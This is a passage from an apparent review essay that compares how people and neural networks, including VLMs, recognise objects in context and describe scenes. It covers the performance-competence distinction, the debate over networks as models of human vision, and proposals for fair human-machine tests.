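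People and a network can make the same mistake for different reasons. In Kul and Wills's brief free-naming test, people often called helmets balls, bowls, mugs or plates. Kul and Wills suggest that a kitchen-like setting may have led people to answer "mug" or "plate", which would make this a human version of the sheep mislabelled as a dog. But helmets are also round and smooth, so people might have made the same mistakes without the kitchen-like setting.

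A small change to an experiment can reveal a difference between viewers who had seemed alike. In *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, Collet, Fize and VanRullen (2015) asked 15 people and two trained rhesus monkeys to decide whether a picture contained an animal. Both species did better when animals appeared in natural scenes and objects in man-made ones. The researchers then replaced the scenes with noise that kept the average strength of coarse and fine patterns but scrambled their arrangement. The monkeys still did better when the noise came from the matching kind of scene, but in people the effect disappeared or even reversed. The monkeys could apparently get the effect from simple image statistics that didn't help people, even though both species had shown a similar effect on real scenes. The study tested only two monkeys, but testing one network and its copies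 hardly gives a larger sample.

*When Pigs Fly* reports a correlation of 0.89 between CRTNet's accuracy and people's across 12 combinations of context and object size. A version of CRTNet that based its answer on the cropped object alone had the same correlation, so the correlation can't show that CRTNet used context as people did. The crop includes a few surrounding pixels, and large objects were easier for both people and models, which may account for much of the match.

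### Describing a whole scene

Naming one marked object is an artificial task, and VLMs can do much more. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, compared how 19 VLMs and 227 people described 307 everyday scenes. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time and measured how much the descriptions changed. If $d_j$ is a description of the original scene and $d'_k$ one of the edited scene, the importance of object $o$ is

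$$\text{importance}(o)=1-\text{average similarity of }d_j\text{ and }d'_k.$$

A language model turns each description into a vector, and the similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If removing a dog changes the descriptions more than removing any other object, the dog is the scene's key object. No participant saw more than one version of a scene.

The models agreed with people about the key object in 57 to 65% of the scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Compared with people, the models gave more importance to whether an object was large, central or visually striking, and less to whether it was a person. Wen and colleagues found that the models' reliance on size contributed most to the gap.

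These are differences in what models and people mention, so they don't show that a model failed to recognise the less important objects. The 73% is also a demanding standard because it compares groups of about five people. Averaging removes individual quirks, so a single person would probably match the group less often. Even so, the study found the same kind of difference across all 19 models, and it doesn't depend on a fixed list of labels.

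### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, gave a general account of these problems in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). The paper distinguishes *competence*, which is what a system knows or can do, from *performance*, which is what it does in a particular test. A person who misses a rotated violin shown for 40 ms may still be able to recognise it, and a network may give an odd label because its list of labels doesn't include the one a person would use.

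Firestone argues that a fair comparison should remove such superficial limits or impose them on both sides. Researchers can give machines human-like limits, such as a blurred view away from the centre of gaze, or give people machine-like ones, such as a fixed list of answers. Where neither would make sense, they can adapt the task to each side, as psychologists do when they compare animal species.

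The distinction helps interpret some of the errors in earlier sections. Two labelled examples and a hint made GPT-4.1 much better at counting the legs of altered animals, which means many of its original errors were failures of performance. The same help did little for o4-mini, which suggests a real weakness in counting, at least from those pictures.

But the distinction could also excuse almost any failure. Defenders of a model can always suggest that a better prompt would have revealed the missing ability, so the suggestion means little until somebody finds that prompt. Safety depends on performance in actual use. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian in an unlikely place is just as dangerous even if its network could have detected the pedestrian in a closer crop.

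### Are networks good models of human vision?

Some researchers compare networks with people to explain how human vision works. They often point out that networks classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised much of this research in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), arguing that good predictions don't show which features produced them. Shape, texture and background tend to go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a person who relies on shape. Bowers and colleagues call for controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, and they argue that networks explain almost none of the results psychologists have obtained this way.

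Some published replies to Bowers and colleagues disagreed strongly. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network can guide the design of the next. James DiCarlo and colleagues objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model that works on arbitrary images, and defended shared benchmarks as a way to make progress. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks would have an important role in future models of human vision.

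The experiments by Jacob and colleagues suggest that "almost none" is too strong, because their networks showed several known effects without being trained to. After learning to classify objects, for example, VGG-16 treated left-right mirror images as more alike than upside-down ones, as people do. It also had more trouble with incongruent scenes. But it didn't show human-like processing of 3D shape, partly hidden objects or an object's natural parts.

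One of their controls supports the point about hidden causes. Neurons in some visual areas of a monkey's brain respond to several objects at roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. An untrained VGG-16 matched this rule perfectly, but only because it responded in nearly the same way to every image. Without that check, the match might have looked like evidence of brain-like processing.

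Both sides can accept that networks and people are worse at naming objects in the wrong surroundings. They disagree about how much this resemblance explains, and experiments like the scrambled-scene experiment are a good way to find out.

### What a fair test would hold constant

To compare how much scenes mislead people and models, researchers should place the same objects in fitting and unfitting scenes, using the crossed design described for pasted objects. They should also show each object alone, to tell whether a fitting scene helps or an unfitting one hurts. They should not choose the test pictures based on the mistakes that either people or models make.

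Several other conditions need to match or vary systematically:

- **Viewing.** People should do the test both briefly and without a time limit, with eye tracking in the longer version. If people see a box around the object, the model should get one too.
- **Answers.** Both should choose from the same names or answer the same open question. Independent judges should mark the open answers without knowing who gave them.
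- **Practice.** Both should get the same examples and hints. Odd scenes should be rare enough that people don't learn to expect them, and the analysis should look separately at the first few.
- **Scoring.** Results should include odds as well as percentage points, false alarms as well as misses, and the particular wrong answers. Researchers should report the spread between individual people, since an average may describe nobody.

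Prior experience is the hardest thing to equalise between people and networks. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) reduced the difference by replacing familiar objects in simulated homes with invented ones called fribbles, so that a fribble might appear where a microwave usually stands. People watched 40 short training clips and then had to infer from the surroundings which fribble was behind a black box. They did better than chance, even without being told the objects' names. Several networks did better than the people, including SeCo, which Liu and colleagues had designed for this purpose.

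That result doesn't show that networks are generally better at learning what belongs where. People who trained for longer in a laboratory, with a better-organised course, scored 9.7 points higher than online participants. The networks had already learned from large collections of photographs. Only the fribbles were new to people, who could use what they knew about kitchens and bathrooms, such as where a microwave goes. Even if researchers invented the rooms too, people would still have spent years learning that objects rest on surfaces and hide what is behind them.
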